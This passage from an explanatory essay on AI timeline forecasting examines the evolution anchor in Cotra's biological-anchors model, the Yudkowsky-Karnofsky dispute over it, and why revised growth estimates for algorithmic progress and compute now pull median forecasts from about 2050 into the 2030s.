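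Evolution's computation supports only the last row of the table. Karnofsky relied on brain-sized models learning very long tasks for the 2060 date. He also used the computation of all animals in history for 2100, which he considered a very conservative requirement.

The date is conservative only if 10^41 FLOP is enough, and the environment and luck could both raise the requirement. If they raised it to 5 × 10^54 FLOP, the date would be another 20 years later at fivefold annual growth and 92 years later at the 2012 rate. Even if 10^41 FLOP is a sound upper limit, we know little about how far below it the real requirement lies.

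### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He described somebody around 2006 who had added up all the computation in the brains of our evolutionary past, reached more than 10^40 operations, and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky thought the figure was absurdly large. He thought people would consider a method that needed so much computation only because it required no idea of how to design a mind.

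Yudkowsky argued that evolution and engineers use computation too differently for the total used by one to predict the total needed by the other. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive as soon as computers can draw 20 watts. We can see why that comparison fails because we know how brains and chips use energy. He thought comparing computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how brains and future AI systems use it.

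On his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Hardware trends help only with the first of these. As researchers learn more, the amount they need falls. Evolution shows that it will probably drop below the amount they have eventually, but not how quickly it is falling.

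Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that this criticism mostly addresses claims Cotra did not make. Her calculation doesn't require anyone to use current methods. Once the methods she describes become affordable, somebody may succeed with them or with something cheaper. A new method would therefore make her date too late, but the date would still be valid as an upper bound. Cotra expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very near future and to underestimate it over the long term.

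Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. A limit holds only if the compute-intensive method works at all, and he thought it "probably false" that the language models of the time would work. He expected a much larger model with GPT-3's exact design to level off not far above GPT-3's ability. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design would probably work, given decades of further improvements.

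Later models support Karnofsky on this point, since larger versions of broadly similar systems have kept improving, although developers also changed how they train them. These models provide no evidence about whether a replay of evolution would work.

Yudkowsky also mentioned Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave 2050, which was 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely, that his own median was 40 years away, and that some people who had studied the same report expected 15 years or less. He also thought "a few decades" had been a good answer for the past few decades. He thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 looked impressive in hindsight compared with the common belief that human-level AI was nowhere in sight.

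He did concede that Cotra's estimates give no reason to abandon an early date that someone holds on other grounds. An estimate of 10^41 FLOP might help persuade someone who expects AI in 500 years, but it gives someone who expects it in five no reason to change their mind. The two men therefore disagree less about evolution than it first appears.

### Why a median near 2050 now looks late

In his review, Alexander wrote that a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and that current estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. Alexander traced most of the error to the growth of effective compute, using a comparison by John Crox. Cotra had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. (Epoch AI's figure for actual computation, without algorithmic progress, also happens to be 3.6-fold.)

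Starting from 2020, an increase of 12 orders of magnitude would take until 2042 at 3.6-fold annual growth, but only until 2032 at 10.7-fold.

Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but she badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years, partly because nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI directly. Alexander's review gives a halving time of about eight months. He explains that progress is faster on difficult tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had said she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

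The evolution anchor had little to do with the error. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. Keeping only a brain-sized model that learns tasks lasting hours to days would barely have changed the forecast. This agrees with the estimate above that removing the evolution anchor brings the median forward by about three years. Correcting the growth figures has a much larger effect. In 2023, Tom Davidson had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by allowing for AI that speeds up its own development. When Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

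David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the review, found another weakness, which Alexander discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, based partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

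The evolution anchor has the same problem. A count of nematodes gives 10^41 FLOP in any year, so it can't determine which year's algorithms the total applies to. Cotra treated the total as the requirement for 2020 algorithms and subtracted later progress. If algorithms improved threefold a year, starting in 2000 instead would subtract another 9.5 orders of magnitude, although her limits on total algorithmic progress would reduce the effect.

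### What current forecasts rely on

Evolutionary estimates once reached many people through Cotra's work. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a March 2023 survey in which her report was the second most common source that people deferred to on AI timelines, after their own view. Those who deferred to it relied indirectly on evolutionary estimates, but only through an anchor with a weight of 10%.

Recent forecasts depend more on observable trends, which don't require an estimate of what evolution did. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends now centre on the 2030s. They identify the informative inputs as growth in computation, investment, and the regular improvement of models with scale. They also recommend tracking how long a task AI systems can complete on their own and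 how much AI research they can automate.

Surveys give later dates, but the dates depend strongly on the question. In the most recent large survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters still have few resolved predictions to check their methods against, so the shift towards earlier dates does not prove that the new dates are accurate.

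Some current forecasts still rely on the anchors. Crox's date of 2030, for instance, comes from Davidson's update of Cotra's model. But a requirement of 10^41 FLOP has little effect on a median in the 2030s, because no project could reach it before about 2045 even if fivefold growth continued. Giving that requirement a 10% chance mainly raises a forecaster's probability that human-level AI arrives much later, or not this century.
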